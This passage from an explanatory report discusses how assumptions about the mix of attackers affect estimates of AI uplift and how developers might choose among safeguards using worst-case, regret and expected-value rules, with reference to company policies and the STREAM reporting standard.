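A company might want to conclude that AI helps attackers at all, that it helps them by a given amount, or that its help crosses a threshold. The second conclusion depends most on assumptions about who the attackers are, because an estimate such as the 3.3 points from Righetti's implied mix of attackers is wrong under almost any other mix.

A conclusion about whether average uplift exceeds a threshold can withstand larger changes in the assumed mix of attackers if the average is far from that threshold. No mix of Righetti's three attacker types could bring average uplift to 25 points. But a modest increase in the share of trained attackers would raise it from 3.3 points to above 5, and a decision about a safeguard might depend on whether it exceeds 5.

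The conclusion that AI helps at all depends least on the mix of attackers, because every type gains something in Righetti's model. The mix would matter if AI helped some types and hindered others. For example, if untrained people gained 10 points and trained people lost 5 by following bad advice, the average gain would fall to zero once two-thirds of attackers were trained. Unmeasured differences between attackers and volunteers are a much stronger reason to doubt this conclusion than uncertainty about the mix.

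### Choosing a safeguard when the answer is a range

Suppose a company accepts that average uplift could be about 2 points or about 14, roughly the values under the attacker mixes that experts A and B assumed earlier. It can release its model with no new safeguard, with a basic filter that halves the uplift, or with a strict filter that removes it. Filters also do harm, for example by refusing legitimate researchers. In this invented example, each point of remaining uplift does 1 unit of harm, the basic filter does 3 units and the strict filter does 9.

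| | Total loss if A is right | Total loss if B is right | Largest regret | Expected loss if B has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2 | 14 | 5 | **4.4** |
| Basic filter | 4 | 10 | **2** | 5.2 |
| Strict filter | 9 | **9** | 7 | 9 |

Three common decision rules pick three different options, shown in bold.

- Acting on the worst case means choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The strict filter never costs more than 9 units, while the others could cost 10 or 14.
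- Regret is the difference between an option's loss and the loss of the best option in the same situation. If B is right, having no safeguard costs 14 units when the strict filter would have cost 9, a regret of 5. The basic filter has the smallest maximum regret, at 2 units.
- Acting on an expected value means weighting each loss by its probability. With a 20% chance that B is right, having no safeguard is the cheapest option on average.

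The worst case depends entirely on the most extreme mix of attackers the company takes seriously. If B's uplift were 11 points instead of 14, the basic filter would have the smallest maximum loss. If a company also allows for large unmeasured differences between attackers and volunteers, the worst case may be so bad that it justifies almost any safeguard.

Minimising regret avoids some of this, because it also counts the losses from unnecessary caution. But regret compares each option with the best one available, so adding a new option can change which of the old ones looks best.

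Calculating the expected value requires a probability for B, which no uplift trial can provide. In the example, having no safeguard is best if that probability is below one-third, the basic filter is best between one-third and five-sixths, and the strict filter is best above five-sixths. A company therefore only needs to judge which of these ranges the probability falls in.

Compared with no safeguard, the basic filter prevents 1 unit of harm if A is right and 7 if B is right. Whoever is right, the company should add the filter if it costs less than 1 unit and leave it out if it costs more than 7. The disagreement about attackers affects this choice only if the cost is between 1 and 7 units.

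Some safeguards require enough resources for this uncertainty to matter. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI introduced it after concluding that a model might have reached the company's critical cyber threshold. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its protections against known biological and chemical weapons, and a slightly lower uplift estimate would be unlikely to change that plan.

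Better information about attackers can also reduce the company's expected loss. With a 20% chance that B is right, the company expects to lose 4.4 units if it adds no safeguard. If it could find out who was right before deciding, it would add no safeguard if A was right and the strict filter if B was, for an average loss of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4 units. Research that settled the question would therefore be worth up to 1 unit to the company.

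None of the thresholds quoted above includes a rule for choosing within a range of uplift estimates. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and is closest to planning for bad cases. Google deems safeguards adequate if they reduce the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level, in proportion to the risk and taking innovation into account, which is closer to weighing expected harms against expected benefits.

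Google also considers past incidents. It requires stronger safeguards if data suggest that people often try to misuse models with a given capability, and allows weaker ones if such attempts are rare. Evidence about attackers can therefore change Google's decision even when the uplift estimate stays the same, although many attempts may never become known.

### What companies should report

Outsiders can check these judgements only if companies publish enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests clearly, developed with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard does not judge the quality of the tests themselves. It mainly covers benchmarks, which test a model on its own, but includes preliminary guidance on uplift studies.

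Under STREAM, a company should explain which threat its test is relevant to and what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. If it compares the model with people, it should describe who they were, how it recruited them and how it got them to perform at their best. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies sometimes claim a model scores above the human average without saying how expert those humans were. A company should also state what evidence would disprove its conclusions, and disclose notable disagreements about what the results mean.

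A company could meet every item on STREAM's summary checklist without comparing its human sample with likely attackers. This may not matter much for a benchmark, where people only provide a baseline for the model's score, but an uplift trial measures the people's own performance. If a report gave the volunteers' average age and education but only one overall success rate for each trial group, readers could not recalculate uplift for a different mix of attackers.

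*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each user group and level of expertise, and STREAM requires stating what would rule a capability out. A company that did both could commit, before a trial begins, to how it would interpret the results. For example, it could announce that an interval entirely below 5 points would rule out significant help for people with bachelor's degrees, and that the trial would support no conclusion about people with PhDs.
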